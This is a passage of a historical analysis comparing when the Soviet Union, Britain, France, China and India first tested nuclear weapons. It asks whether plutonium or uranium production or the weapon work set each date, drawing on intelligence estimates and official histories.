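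The analysts rejected this inference in their report of 1 June 1947. The calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, and they thought the Soviet Union had too little ore to support them. They put its supplies at 514 tons of uranium oxide already available and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserve. That might have been too little for a large programme, but it was ample for one reactor, since Reactor A held less than a third as much uranium as the available oxide contained. The analysts had treated a limit on how many bombs the Soviet Union could eventually make as a limit on when it could make the first.

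Their forecast of when the Soviet Union would get its first bomb depended little on their estimate of its ore. In the summer of 1948 they decided that Soviet reserves were larger than they had thought. They raised their estimate of the 1955 stockpile to as many as 50 bombs, but did not change the date of the first one. In September 1949 Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained to the director of an "almost total failure" and blamed ore estimates based entirely on geological reasoning.

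By the summer of 1949 the analysts had identified heavy water as another limit. The US State Department note accompanying the July estimate reported definite proof of a large Soviet heavy water programme. If the Soviets relied only on heavy water reactors, they could not have enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951, because heavy water was the "absolutely limiting factor". The estimate was reasonable for that route, even slightly early. But the note also reported "not even low grade rumors" of reactor-grade graphite in the Soviet Union, although a graphite reactor had been running there for over a year.

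In their June 1947 report, the analysts assumed, as a worst case, that the Soviet Union had just reached the stage of the first American reactor and would progress as fast as the Manhattan Project had. This put the first Soviet bomb in January 1950, which they called the "absolute lower limit". But F-1, the first Soviet reactor, had started about five months before the report. The same calculation from the correct date gives July 1949, a month before the actual test.

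## Did Britain and France test as soon as they had plutonium?

Some British scientists had worked on the American bomb design, so Britain did not need to steal it. In August 1943 Britain merged its bomb project with the American one, and it sent a group to Los Alamos. The group included William Penney, a mathematician who later led the design of the British bomb, and Klaus Fuchs, the Soviet spy. An American law of August 1946 ended technical cooperation, and British scientists still in the United States lost access to papers they had written days earlier. At that point Britain had scientists who knew how to make a plutonium bomb, but it did not yet have any plutonium.

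Britain tested its first bomb on 3 October 1952, more than three years after the Soviet Union. It should have been quicker if learning to design a weapon were the slow part of a bomb programme.

France started with less than Britain. Its atomic scientists had spent the war working on reactors and plutonium chemistry, mostly in Canada. The French parliament funded plutonium reactors in 1952, before any French government had decided to build a bomb, and France first tested one on 13 February 1960. The length of the French programme therefore depends on whether it is counted from the funding of the reactors or from the decision to build a bomb.

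### Britain approved the plants before the bomb

On 18 December 1945 a small cabinet committee approved a reactor and a plant to separate its plutonium, "with the highest urgency and importance". They were expected to cost £20 million and produce enough plutonium for fifteen bombs a year. Ministers did not decide to make bombs until 8 January 1947, in another small committee. Gowing and Arnold's official history, *Independence and Deterrence*, says that the decision "emerged" from a body of general assumptions about Britain's place in the world, and that no immediate military threat prompted it.

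The two halves of the project therefore started at different times. Christopher Hinton, the engineer responsible for the plants, set up his headquarters in February 1946. Penney spent much of that year helping the Americans with their tests at Bikini Atoll. He sent in a plan for a weapons section in November, but nobody told him about the January decision until May 1947. His first planning meeting took place in June.

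The scientists who had stayed in Britain had favoured making U-235, while those who had worked in the United States had favoured plutonium. Plutonium was chosen because a reactor was cheaper than an enrichment plant of equivalent output. In May 1946 General Groves advised the British not to build a reactor, because the ones at Hanford were having problems. That revived the case for an enrichment plant, at an estimated £30 to £40 million. In October the committee was about to reject the plant as too expensive when Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, arrived late and insisted that Britain must have it "whatever it costs".

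Britain eventually built both kinds of plant, but its enrichment plant, at Capenhurst near Chester, produced no HEU until 1954. A British programme that relied on uranium would probably have tested at least a year or two later than 1952, unless the government had put enrichment first and paid to speed it up.

### The Windscale reactors

Uranium ore was a smaller problem for Britain than for the Soviet Union. The British shared the output of the Belgian Congo with the Americans through the Combined Development Trust, and had received 1,350 long tons by the end of 1946. Supplies were still limited, and Britain cancelled one reactor in 1949.

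Hinton's engineers first assumed they would copy Hanford and cool the reactors with water. This would have required a large supply of very pure water, and suddenly losing it could have caused a serious accident. The Americans had dealt with that danger by building far from any city. In Britain the only places remote enough were in the north and west of Scotland. By April 1947 Hinton had persuaded Lord Portal, who ran the programme, to cool the reactors with gas. Helium was the best gas, but it came mainly from the United States, which would not supply it for weapons work, so the engineers settled on air.

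Air cooling probably saved time, because the engineers did not have to find the water or build in the Highlands. They could use a former explosives factory on the Cumberland coast, which they renamed Windscale. Air cooling was also less safe in the long run, as a fire in October 1957 closed both reactors for good.

Construction began in September 1947. In 1948 the American physicist Walter Zinn visited Britain with information about how graphite behaves in a reactor, and the engineers had to change the layout of blocks that workers were already machining. The first reactor started in October 1950 and the second in June 1951. The first started 38 months after Britain's first experimental reactor, which had started in August 1947. The same step had taken the United States 21 months and the Soviet Union 18.

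Britain was short of nearly everything, and early in 1947 factories had to stop for lack of coal. From January 1946 to March 1953 the government spent £44 million on building nuclear weapons facilities. That was less than a tenth of the cost of the Manhattan Project at the exchange rates of the time, although the American total also includes the cost of running the plants. In project-planning terms, the British programme was closer to its normal duration than to its crash duration.

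Builders finished the reprocessing plant on schedule in April 1951, but it stood idle for ten months, until the first used fuel arrived on 25 February 1952. The fuel needed time in the reactor, and then about five months under water while the most intense radioactivity died away. The reactors were therefore on the critical path for British plutonium, while the reprocessing plant had some slack.

The reactors then produced less than planned. According to Nuclear Engineering International, their combined design output was 100 kg of plutonium a year, enough for about a dozen bombs by the IAEA's measure of 8 kg each. Gowing and Arnold attribute the shortfall to faulty design calculations. The first piece of plutonium metal, cast on 31 March 1952, was too impure for a bomb. Staff at Windscale had to take extraordinary measures to send Penney a first shipment in June and enough for a core by his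 deadline of 1 August.

Canada helped Britain with research, but probably with little else. After 1946 its NRX reactor was the only source of plutonium open to British chemists. Britain received used fuel from the reactor from mid-1948, and a pilot plant in Canada tested the British separation process until 1950. This let the chemists design the Windscale plant before Windscale had made any plutonium. Canadian plutonium may also have gone into the first core, but it cannot have been enough for a whole core, because Windscale still had to rush to supply plutonium in the summer of 1952.

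### Was the British weapon team waiting?

Penney's team seems to have been busy. He had asked for 220 staff, but by mid-1948 it was clear that he needed nearly 500, which meant taking people from other defence projects and scrapping some of those projects. In October 1948 he asked for a separate site. The search took six months, the Royal Air Force refused to give up the first airfield chosen, and the team took over Aldermaston in Berkshire only in April 1950. Meanwhile, the team had a long argument with another weapons establishment over who would keep the best engineers.

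The team finished its part at almost the same time as Windscale. Factories delivered the shaped explosives for the bomb in 1952. Aldermaston got its plutonium-handling building in April 1952, the month the first plutonium was due. Construction there peaked in 1953, after the test, with more than 4,000 people on the site.

These dates may mean that the weapon work was slow, and that neither the building nor the bomb would have been ready for plutonium a year earlier. Or they may mean that the managers timed the building and the explosives to match the plutonium, since there was no point in having them sooner. The April handover fits the second explanation rather well. But the fight over staff suggests that Penney was asking for more than the government would give him, which he probably wouldn't have done if he had time to spare.

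The project's response to its plutonium shortage is better evidence. By 1949 the government was aiming to test in late 1952, and it met that date even though the reactors underperformed. It did so because Windscale made a special effort to get plutonium out and because improvements to the bomb cut the amount it needed by 15%. Meeting the date despite a shortfall would normally count against the idea that material sets the pace, but managers have no reason to make such an effort over a job with slack. So by the spring of 1952 plutonium was the pacing item, or at least one of two. The smaller requirement also shortened the wait for material, whereas the final design at Los Alamos had increased the requirement.

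Britain tested its first bomb on 3 October, about nine weeks after the deadline at the start of August for having enough plutonium. The Americans took a similar time to go from having enough plutonium to the Trinity test.

Britain might have had nuclear weapons well before late 1952 if it had got them from the United States instead of making its own. After the Soviet test in August 1949, the United States offered to make bombs for British use if Britain gave up its programme. The British government refused to depend on another country for such a weapon, but suggested it could stop producing bombs if it received American ones to keep in Britain under its own control. Several senior Americans opposed the idea, and the arrest of Fuchs in February 1950 ended it.

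### France began with the plutonium

France created its atomic energy commission, the CEA, in October 1945, and the founding decree listed national defence among its purposes. Its first scientific head, the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, was a communist and opposed military work, according to the Académie de l'air et de l'espace (2020), a French aerospace academy. The government dismissed him in 1950. Francis Perrin succeeded him as scientific head, and Pierre Guillaumat, who wanted France to have the bomb, took over the administration in 1951.

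By then the commission had its first experimental reactor, which started in 1948, and a French source of uranium in the Limousin. In 1949 its chemists isolated their first milligram of plutonium. France had no prospect of enriching uranium on a large scale, so plutonium was the only realistic route.

In July 1952 the French parliament voted a five-year atomic energy plan worth 38 billion francs, or roughly $110 million at the official rate, to build two graphite reactors. The plan had no stated military aim. The commission's own history, CEA (2025), says it was too early for one, because civil and military programmes begin with the same steps and a state can choose between them only after completing those steps. It also says the plan would soon give France notable quantities of fissile material. Communist deputies proposed an amendment to forbid France from making nuclear weapons. Félix Gaillard,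 the junior minister behind the plan, replied that it would be strange for France to refuse on principle to make them when so many other countries were doing so, and the amendment lost by a large majority.

Mongin (1991), in *La genèse de l'armement nucléaire français*, a doctoral thesis covering 1945 to 1958, finds no political decision for a weapons programme before 1954. For two years, then, France was building a plutonium industry without having decided whether to use it for bombs. The Académie de l'air et de l'espace is more direct about the intention, saying that Guillaumat started the reactors at Marcoule in the Rhône valley in 1954 to make military-quality plutonium.

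France nearly accepted a treaty limit on its plutonium. It had signed an agreement with five neighbours to create a European Defence Community with a common army. West Germany had already renounced nuclear weapons, and to avoid discriminating against it, the treaty would have limited the other members to 500 grams of plutonium a year. At that rate France would have needed twelve years to collect the 6 kg used in the Nagasaki bomb. The limit applied only to the material, not to bomb designers. The French parliament rejected the treaty in August 1954.

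Pierre Mendès France, the prime minister, called a meeting on 26 December 1954 that concluded in favour of building nuclear weapons and nuclear submarines, and of keeping the weapons secret. His government fell in February without taking a formal decision. But three days after the meeting, the commission created a bureau to design the bomb, under the uninformative name Bureau of General Studies. The bureau was at work by March 1955 and bought its first site with money from the secret services. That May the defence ministry agreed to provide 20 billion francs for purposes including a third reactor and a plutonium separation plant, and a secret decree set aside 100 billion francs for military uses of atomic energy.

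The 1952 plan paid for France's first reactors, which would have made plutonium whatever Mendès France had decided. But that plutonium would have stayed inside the used fuel without the separation plant, which was among the projects in the 1955 agreement. This complicates the idea that France had its material before its decision.

Political support still wavered. Guy Mollet, who became prime minister in 1956, opposed a French bomb at first but came to support it during the year. In November 1956 the commission and the armed forces agreed how to divide the work, and the commission was to make a prototype once the government ordered it. On 11 April 1958 Gaillard, by then prime minister, ordered both to be ready for a first series of test explosions from the first quarter of 1960. General de Gaulle confirmed the order on 22 July.

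Any of these dates could serve as the start of the French programme.

| Possible start | Date | Time to first test |
|---|---|---|
| Britain approves a reactor and a separation plant | December 1945 | 6 years 9 months |
| Britain decides to make bombs | January 1947 | 5 years 9 months |
| France founds its atomic energy commission | October 1945 | 14 years 4 months |
| French parliament votes the five-year plan | July 1952 | 7 years 7 months |
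| Mendès France's meeting | December 1954 | 5 years 2 months |
| French commission and armed forces divide the work | November 1956 | 3 years 2 months |
| Gaillard orders a test | April 1958 | 1 year 10 months |

The choice of start date can reverse a comparison. Britain was ten months faster than France counting from the approval of the reactors, but seven months slower counting from the first decision in favour of a bomb. Researchers who compare many programmes need a rule for choosing the date, and a programme like the French one will look fast or slow depending on the rule.

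### Which was late in France, the plutonium or the weapon?

The first Marcoule reactor, G1, started in January 1956 and, according to the CEA, had an output of 10 kg of plutonium a year. Two larger reactors, G2 and G3, followed in July 1958 and June 1959. *La bombe A française*, published in the military weekly La Vie militaire the day before the 1960 test, gives these dates and notes that France had no plutonium to work with until the Marcoule reactors were running.

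When the separation plant opened in January 1958, G1 had been running for two years. If the reactor ran at its stated rate, its used fuel already held about 20 kg of plutonium, enough for two or three bombs. It may have run more slowly at first, but even at half that rate the fuel would have held enough for one bomb. France therefore had used fuel from its first reactor before it had a separation plant to process it, the reverse of the order in Britain.

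The CIA estimated before the test that France had probably obtained 15 to 25 kg of plutonium from Marcoule by mid-1959, enough for two to four bombs at 6 or 8 kg each. France therefore had enough for a first device at least seven months before it tested one, and the gap was almost certainly longer. If Marcoule had produced plutonium at a steady rate from January 1958, the first 8 kg would have been ready between June and October of that year, 16 to 20 months before the test.

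These figures are uncertain. The plant probably started slowly, so France would have had its first 8 kg later than they suggest. The CIA was also estimating from outside the programme and had misjudged the Soviet one ten years earlier, although France was an ally with a far less secret nuclear industry. The French device may have used more than 8 kg. But plutonium would have set the date of the test only if it had been much scarcer than the CIA thought.

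So something else took longer, possibly the weapon work. The CIA wrote that weapons development in France did not get public support and high priority until 1958, four years after building began at Marcoule. Photographs in the CEA history show engineers testing a mock-up of the device in 1959. The designers had started early on some parts, and the army's explosives service had done theoretical studies since 1951, but the designers were evidently still working when France probably had the plutonium for a first core.

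The test site may also have limited how soon France could test. The government chose Reggane, an oasis in the Algerian Sahara, in July 1957, and the armed forces then had to build a base and a firing range in the desert before they could test a bomb.

Politics also affected the timing. Nearly two years ahead, Gaillard ordered a test for the first quarter of 1960, and it took place on schedule in the middle of that quarter. When he signed the order, the separation plant had been open for three months and the weapon work was only just becoming a priority, so the date was presumably the earliest that his advisers thought safe. He also asked for a series of explosions, which needed more than one core. Planners might therefore have waited for more plutonium, though by the CIA's figures France had enough for at least two cores by mid-1959.

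A shortage of plutonium may also have delayed the French weapon by holding up research that needed the metal itself, such as work on how to shape it and measurements of how it behaves. The commission's chemists isolated their first gram only in 1954, and they could not have had kilograms before 1958. Los Alamos had the same difficulty in 1944. If much of the French work between 1958 and 1960 was of this kind, opening the separation plant a year earlier would have brought the test forward, but by less than a year.

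### The gaps compared

| | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experimental reactor | December 1942 | December 1946 | August 1947 | 1948 |
| First production reactor | September 1944 | June 1948 | October 1950 | January 1956 |
| First plutonium test | July 1945 | August 1949 | October 1952 | February 1960 |
| First production reactor to test | 10 months | 14 months | 24 months | 49 months |
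| Material-to-test gap | About 2 months at most | Under 4½ months | About 2 months | At least 7 months, perhaps 16 to 20 |

Britain's gap between having plutonium and testing was about as short as possible for a first programme, and France's was several times longer. Penney's group took 64 months from its first planning meeting to the test, while the French bureau took 59 months from when it began work. The French had no Los Alamos veterans to lead them, but they had better computers and could draw on what others had published since the war.

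If knowing the design had determined how long the work took, the British should have been well ahead. Either Penney's team timed its work to the arrival of the plutonium, or shortages of staff and buildings cancelled out its advantage, or both. The dates alone don't show which, but they do suggest that knowing how Fat Man worked helped a later programme less than the British might have hoped.

Plutonium took France years to make, even though it had enough for a bomb long before it tested one. France needed six to seven years to get from the vote of July 1952 to enough separated plutonium for a bomb, and Britain had taken a little over six and a half years from the approval of its first reactor. If France had waited until the meeting of December 1954 to order its reactors, and had built them at the same speed, it would have had its first core between the end of 1960 and the end of 1961. The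 weapon was ready by February 1960, so France would have had to wait nearly a year or more for the plutonium. A government that had just decided it wanted a bomb might have spent more and built faster, as the secret decree of 1955 suggests, but it would have had to save nearly a year to have the plutonium ready in time.

Weapon work was the slowest part of France's programme only because the country had started work on plutonium two and a half years earlier, under a plan that did not mention bombs.

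## Why did China test a uranium bomb first, and what set the date?

The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France all used plutonium in their first tests. China, the fifth country to test, used HEU on 16 October 1964. It had set out to make both materials with Soviet help and had expected to pursue plutonium first. But the Soviet Union withdrew its engineers in August 1960, when neither plant was finished, and China put its effort into the enrichment plant, which was closer to working.

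### The plant that China nearly did without

China started its weapons programme on 15 January 1955, and in April 1956 a delegation went to Moscow to negotiate Soviet help in building a nuclear industry. The delegation did not ask for an enrichment plant at first because such a plant would need huge investment and a great deal of electricity, according to Zhang (2017), *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile*. During the talks the delegates decided that a complete nuclear industry required one. They recalled references to a small American plant that made about 5 kg of HEU a day and cost about $500 million, and they thought China could afford that. The request surprised the Soviet negotiators, but two days later they offered enrichment equipment that the Soviet Union had just retired.

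The two governments signed an agreement that August. A financial crisis then led Chinese officials to consider asking the Soviet Union to enrich Chinese uranium, or postponing enrichment, but in March 1957 they decided to keep the plant and make it much smaller. In October 1957 the Soviet Union also promised China a model atomic bomb and its technical documents, according to *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024).

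Builders started work on the enrichment plant in the spring of 1958, beside the Yellow River near Lanzhou, on land the government had set aside for an aircraft factory. The plant used gaseous diffusion, the method used at the most expensive wartime plant at Oak Ridge. In January 1958, planners chose a site for the plutonium reactor near Jiuquan in the Gobi Desert. Construction seems to have begun there only in March 1960, although Zhang gives March 1959 at one point.

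### What the Soviet engineers left behind

In a letter in June 1959, Moscow told Beijing that it would not hand over the model bomb. China later named its first device 596, after the year and month of the letter. Chinese officials saw that the Soviet engineers might leave too, so late in 1959 they hurried the work at Lanzhou to learn as much as possible from the engineers while they were still there.

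According to an official Chinese history, translated by the Foreign Broadcast Information Service in *Selections From 'China Today'* (1988), Soviet specialists inspected the main building that December and said it would need more than a month of cleaning before anyone could install the equipment. The managers sent in more than 1,400 people, who cleaned it in 24 hours, and the first machines went in on 27 December. The story may be embellished, since it comes from an official history, but Zhang accepts its dates.

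When the Soviet engineers left in August 1960, they took or burned some of the technical documents. By then Lanzhou had a finished main building and most of its main equipment. At Jiuquan, workers had just poured the reactor's concrete base, and the Soviet Union had not delivered the key components. The Second Ministry of Machine Building, which ran the nuclear industry, suspended work on the reactor to save time and concentrated its people and materials on Lanzhou.

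| Step | Uranium at Lanzhou | Plutonium at Jiuquan |
|---|---|---|
| Site chosen | September 1957 | January 1958 |
| Construction began | Spring 1958 | March 1960 |
| Construction suspended | Never | August 1960 to June 1962 |
| Enrichment plant or reactor started | April 1963 | October 1966 |
| First weapon material | January 1964 | Separated from September 1968 |
| First use in a test | October 1964 | December 1968 |

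Subtracting the reactor's 22-month suspension from the actual dates still puts a plutonium test in early 1967, more than two years after the uranium test. This estimate is rough, since a government with no enrichment plant would have given the reactor more money and its best engineers. But it would still have had to build a plant to separate the plutonium. China switched from the Soviet separation method to an American one in 1964, and did not begin building even its small pilot plant until 1965. So the choice in 1960 probably saved China at least a year, and it was possible only because the delegates in Moscow had added an enrichment plant to their list.

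### Getting Lanzhou to run

The Lanzhou plant took almost three and a half years after the Soviet engineers left to produce weapon-grade uranium. In 1961 survey teams found 1,395 problems there, but also found that the basic design was sound and the main equipment complete, except for some important components that the Soviet Union had never sent. The government assigned those components to other ministries, and workers finished installing the equipment in November 1962.

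The plant also needed uranium hexafluoride, the gas that it enriched. The Soviet Union had agreed to supply the gas for the first period of operation, but then refused even to share the technology for making it. While builders worked on a full-size factory for the gas, an institute in Beijing made 18.5 tons in a small pilot facility by October 1963. Lanzhou started its first machines with gas from the pilot facility in April 1963. The full-size factory delivered its first batch only in February 1964, so without the pilot facility Lanzhou would have started ten months later.

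The Lanzhou plant first made uranium enriched to 90% on 14 January 1964. China had also begun work on a nuclear submarine in 1958, but in the early 1960s the state left the submarine reactor out of its construction plans because it was short of money and did not expect to have enough enriched uranium for both submarines and bombs. It approved the submarine project again in 1965, when the plant was running.

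*China Builds the Bomb*, the standard history by John Lewis and Xue Litai, emphasises Chinese self-reliance. Publishers Weekly summarised it as showing that the Chinese accomplished "the greater part of the task without foreign assistance". That is a fair description of the years after 1960 and of the weapon itself, but it understates how much the date of the test depended on Soviet help. The Lanzhou plant ran on Soviet machines, and China had no other source of fissile material until 1968.

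### Were the designers waiting?

Without the model bomb, Chinese scientists had to design their own. They began in early 1960 at an institute in Beijing. According to the official history, by the end of 1962 they understood the theory fairly well and had completed three major experiments, which prepared for the engineering design. In March 1963 Deng Jiaxian, who led the theorists, submitted a preliminary theoretical design. Part of his division then moved on to the hydrogen bomb.

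The theorists therefore finished their main task ten months before Lanzhou made any weapon-grade uranium, and some of them had time to take on another. This is direct evidence of slack in the theoretical work, but not in the rest of the programme. The engineers still had to turn the design into a device, and the base in Qinghai province for developing and making the weapons was not complete until around 1964.

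In December 1962, a month after workers finished installing the equipment at Lanzhou, the government approved a 1964 deadline for the first test. The timing suggests that officials chose the year once they could predict when the uranium would arrive, although theoretical progress would have encouraged them too. With a date fixed, both sides of the project had reason to aim for it and little reason to finish much earlier.

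China tested its first bomb nine months after producing its first weapon-grade uranium, but that initial output was not enough for a bomb. The physicist Ralph Lapp estimated in 1971 that Lanzhou might have made about 136 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year when it started up. At that rate, it would have made one significant quantity, the IAEA's rough measure of the material needed for a first device, by the end of March 1964. A workshop at Jiuquan finished the first HEU core in May and a spare soon afterwards. China therefore took between five and seven months to go from having enough material to testing a bomb. This was longer than the roughly two months Britain and the United States took, but probably shorter than France took.

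During those months the project rehearsed the test and prepared the site. In August 1964 officials tested all the components they would use in the explosion, according to ThePrint's *The story of how China tested its first nuclear bomb*, an extract from a book by the political scientist Taylor Fravel. American satellite photographs showed that the site was still under construction that month. On 16 and 17 September a special commission under Zhou Enlai, the premier, debated when to test. Some members wanted October, others the spring of 1965. Mao Zedong chose October, saying that "since it will scare people, let's do it earlier". The government then moved the date from early to mid-October to avoid the foreign guests coming for the national day. On 11 October Zhou's *Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong, et al* (1964) gave the final window as 15 to 20 October, depending on the weather.

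Politics and weather thus decided the day. They could have delayed the test to 1965 but could not have brought it forward much. If the engineers and the test site had been ready in the spring, and China had tested as soon after finishing the core as the Americans did, the explosion would have come in about July 1964, three months sooner. An earlier supply of uranium would have helped more, but only up to a point. If Lanzhou had started producing a year earlier, in January 1963, the scientists would not yet have submitted a theoretical design, and the weapons factory would have been further from completion. Uranium was the pacing item, with weapon work only a few months behind it.

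For the same reason, the model bomb that Moscow withheld would probably have saved little time. It could have spared the theorists three years of work, but it would not have given China any uranium before 1964.

### Why the Americans expected the test later

American analysts also tried to predict the date from the supply of material. In late 1962 they drafted an intelligence estimate that a test was possible in 1963 but more likely some years later. The Air Force disagreed and forecast 1963 or 1964, as Burr (2014) recounts in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*. In 1963 photographs from spy planes revealed a small reactor at Baotou in northern China. The analysts knew about the plant at Lanzhou but thought it was too small to make enough uranium for a test. They concluded that China's first test would use plutonium, as every earlier nuclear power's had.

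By August 1964, satellite photographs showed a 325-foot tower near Lop Nor in western China, surrounded by bunkers and places for instruments. The CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964), dated 26 August, said that this was almost certainly a nuclear test site and could be ready in about two months. But the analysts thought that China lacked the material for a device. They believed that the Baotou reactor had started in late 1963 at the earliest, and they allowed at least 18 months, more likely two years, between starting a reactor and having a device ready to test, which made mid-1965 the earliest date.

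The analysts admitted that it would be odd to prepare a test site without a device nearly ready. They considered whether China might have a larger reactor that nobody had photographed, or fissile material from abroad, and judged both unlikely. They favoured the explanation that parts of the programme had progressed unevenly. They cited the Lanzhou plant, which they believed was incomplete, as one example of a facility behind schedule, but it had already been making weapon-grade uranium for seven months. On balance, they expected the test after the end of 1964.

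Soviet diplomats were better informed. In September, the Soviet ambassador told an American official that China could test at almost any time. CIA analysts still thought that, on balance, their own evidence pointed to a later date, unless China had a reactor they had not found.

On 15 October, the day before the test, the CIA's scientific intelligence office changed its forecast. In Chamberlain (1964), *Estimated Imminence of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, it told the agency's deputy director that the test could come at any time and would come within six to eight months. The office had noticed that Baotou had enough electric power for its reactor by March 1963, so the reactor might have started earlier than it had assumed. It still described Lanzhou as only partly complete. The new forecast was right, but the evidence that prompted it had nothing to do with the bomb. Zhang lists only two sites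 where China made plutonium for weapons, and Baotou is not one of them.

The analysts watched the wrong plant. They were correct that China could not test before it had the material, and their allowance of 18 months from starting a plant to testing a bomb would have given the right date for Lanzhou, which started its first machines in April 1963, 18 months before the test in October 1964. The exact match is partly luck, since they had worked out the allowance for a reactor. But an analyst who had known Lanzhou's real progress could have predicted the test to within a few months, without knowing anything about the Chinese weapon design.

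After the explosion the US Air Force analysed the radioactive debris and found that the device had used HEU. A State Department report of 2 November could not explain where the HEU had come from. American intelligence thought that Lanzhou had not run for long enough to have produced it, and doubted that the Soviet Union would have supplied weapon-grade uranium. Three weeks later the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, concluded that Lanzhou was the source.

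### When the plutonium came

The government had let work on the Jiuquan reactor resume in June 1962, and in February 1965 it ordered builders to speed up because the hydrogen bomb programme needed the reactor. The reactor started in October 1966, two years after the first test, but ran badly and had reached only 0.5% of its design power by December 1967. The pilot plant began separating plutonium in September 1968, and China first used plutonium in a test that December. *China's Stockpile of Bomb Fuel*, from the Wisconsin Project, an American non-proliferation group, dates the first plutonium to 1967, which is probably when it formed inside the reactor's fuel rather than when anyone could use it. The group describes the device tested in late 1968 as thermonuclear, meaning a hydrogen bomb.

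By then China had already tested a hydrogen bomb without plutonium of its own. It tested the principle in December 1966 and a full-scale bomb on 17 June 1967, 15 months before the pilot plant opened. When Zhou had asked in November 1964 how long the bomb would take, Liu Jie, the head of the Second Ministry, answered three to five years, explaining that his scientists did not yet understand the theory. In February 1965 the ministry set a target of 1968.

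## Did reactors bought from abroad shorten the road in India and Israel?

China had to finish its Soviet enrichment plant alone. India and Israel had an easier start, because Canada built India a plutonium reactor at Trombay, near Bombay, and France built Israel one at Dimona, in the Negev desert. If making fissile material sets the pace of a bomb programme, a state that imports its reactor should get the bomb sooner than one that has to build its own.

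Israel probably had a device by 1967, about nine years after construction began at Dimona. India's reactor was running before Israel's, yet India tested its first device only in May 1974, almost fourteen years after the reactor started.

### A reactor for peaceful purposes

In 1955 Canada agreed to build India a 40-megawatt research reactor, later known as CIRUS. Canada supplied half of the first load of uranium, and the United States supplied the other half and the heavy water, a rare form of water that lets a reactor run on natural uranium. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2006) calls Canada "the true mother of the Indian nuclear bomb". According to the article, India promised to use the reactor and its fissile material only for peaceful purposes. The IAEA did not yet exist, so no IAEA inspectors could check the promise.

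The designers of CIRUS copied NRX, the Canadian reactor whose used fuel British chemists had studied in the late 1940s. CIRUS started on 10 July 1960. NTI's *India Nuclear Overview* puts the reactor's output at 4 to 7 kg of weapon-grade plutonium a year.

India also needed a plant to extract the plutonium. Jawaharlal Nehru, the prime minister, authorised one in July 1958, large enough to process all the fuel from CIRUS. The American company Vitro designed it. Construction began in March 1961 and the plant opened in mid-1964. *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, a doctoral thesis by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, says that India bought equipment from the United States and Europe, and that the Americans trained Indian staff. Suppliers agreed readily because they were not yet worried about an Indian bomb.

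By mid-1964 CIRUS had been running for four years. Even if it had produced plutonium at half the lowest rate NTI gives, its used fuel would have held 8 kg, the IAEA's significant quantity. If the reprocessing plant had separated 4 to 7 kg a year from then on, India would have had its first 8 kg between late 1965 and mid-1966, about eight years before the test.

The plant may have worked more slowly than that, but it had stopped for repairs by 1972, so India must have separated the plutonium for the 1974 test before then, well over a year in advance. It had enough to put 21.8 kg into Purnima, a small test reactor at Trombay, while the bomb took at most 8 kg.

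### What filled the years

China, which had defeated India in a border war in 1962, tested its first bomb in October 1964. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's atomic energy programme, badly wanted one too. According to the Nuclear Museum, an American history site, he said that India could make a device in 18 months with an all-out effort, or in six months with an American blueprint. The United States decided not to help.

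By Bhabha's estimate, a finished design would have saved India a year. The museum calls his figures debatable, and he had reasons to make the job sound quick. But if India had gone ahead in early 1965 and taken the 18 months he estimated, it might have tested a device in the second half of 1966, shortly after the plutonium could have been ready.

It did not go ahead. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri died of a heart attack in January 1966, and Bhabha died in a plane crash less than two weeks later. Indira Gandhi became prime minister, and Raja Ramanna, a physicist who had worked under Bhabha, later led the design of the device. Researchers disagree about whether India had a weapons programme in the following years. Fuhrmann's thesis compares two widely used lists of dates. The list by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way shows a continuous programme from 1964, while the list by Dong-Joon Jo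 and Erik Gartzke shows one programme from 1964 to 1965 and another that began in 1972.

On Jo and Gartzke's dates, India had no weapons programme for about seven years while CIRUS kept making plutonium. It tested about two years after restarting the programme, which is close to Bhabha's 18 months. The weapon work may still have depended partly on plutonium, as it did at Los Alamos, since running Purnima could have taught the physicists how the material behaves. But India had the plutonium for that too. For most of the wait, India had not decided to build the bomb, and once it had, it still needed a finished design.

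Analysts who counted material would have expected India's test much too early. The CIA allowed 18 months between starting a plant and testing a bomb, which had been exactly right for Lanzhou. For the Indian reprocessing plant, the same allowance gives a test at the beginning of 1966. *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) documents that American intelligence had followed India's potential to make weapons since the 1950s, and a satellite photographed Trombay in February 1966. Yet the test on 18 May 1974 surprised Washington. *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (Burr) cites an official post-mortem which found that policymakers had given India low priority and that there was "no sense of urgency" about a possible test.

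### How many years did CIRUS save?

The time Canada and France took to supply a reactor can be compared with the time other states took to build their own.

| Reactor | Who built it | Start of the clock | Reactor started | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windscale, Britain | Britain | Approved December 1945 | October 1950 | 4 years 10 months |
| G1, France | France | Funded July 1952 | January 1956 | 3 years 6 months |
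| CIRUS, India | Canada | Agreed 1955 | July 1960 | About 5 years |
| Dimona, Israel | France | Construction began 1958 | Between 1962 and 1964 | 4 to 6 years |
| Dhruva, India | India | Begun 1973 or 1977 | August 1985 | 8 to 12 years |

Canada took about as long to supply India's CIRUS reactor as Britain had taken to build its own, and longer than France had taken. Importing therefore didn't get India a reactor faster than the leading industrial countries had built theirs, but it was faster than India building one itself. The best guide to how long that would have taken is Dhruva, the larger reactor that Indian engineers later built at Trombay to make plutonium for weapons. By that comparison, importing CIRUS saved three to seven years.

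Dhruva is an imperfect comparison. It had two and a half times the power of CIRUS, and its engineers worked after the 1974 test had made foreign suppliers wary. India was also very short of heavy water. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a hobbyist's collection of histories, says that the Soviet Union promised 200 tonnes in 1976 and 1977 but required inspections for all but the first 50. India opened a heavy water plant at Baroda in late 1977, but an explosion struck it that December. On the other hand, India had far more nuclear engineers in the 1970s than in 1955.

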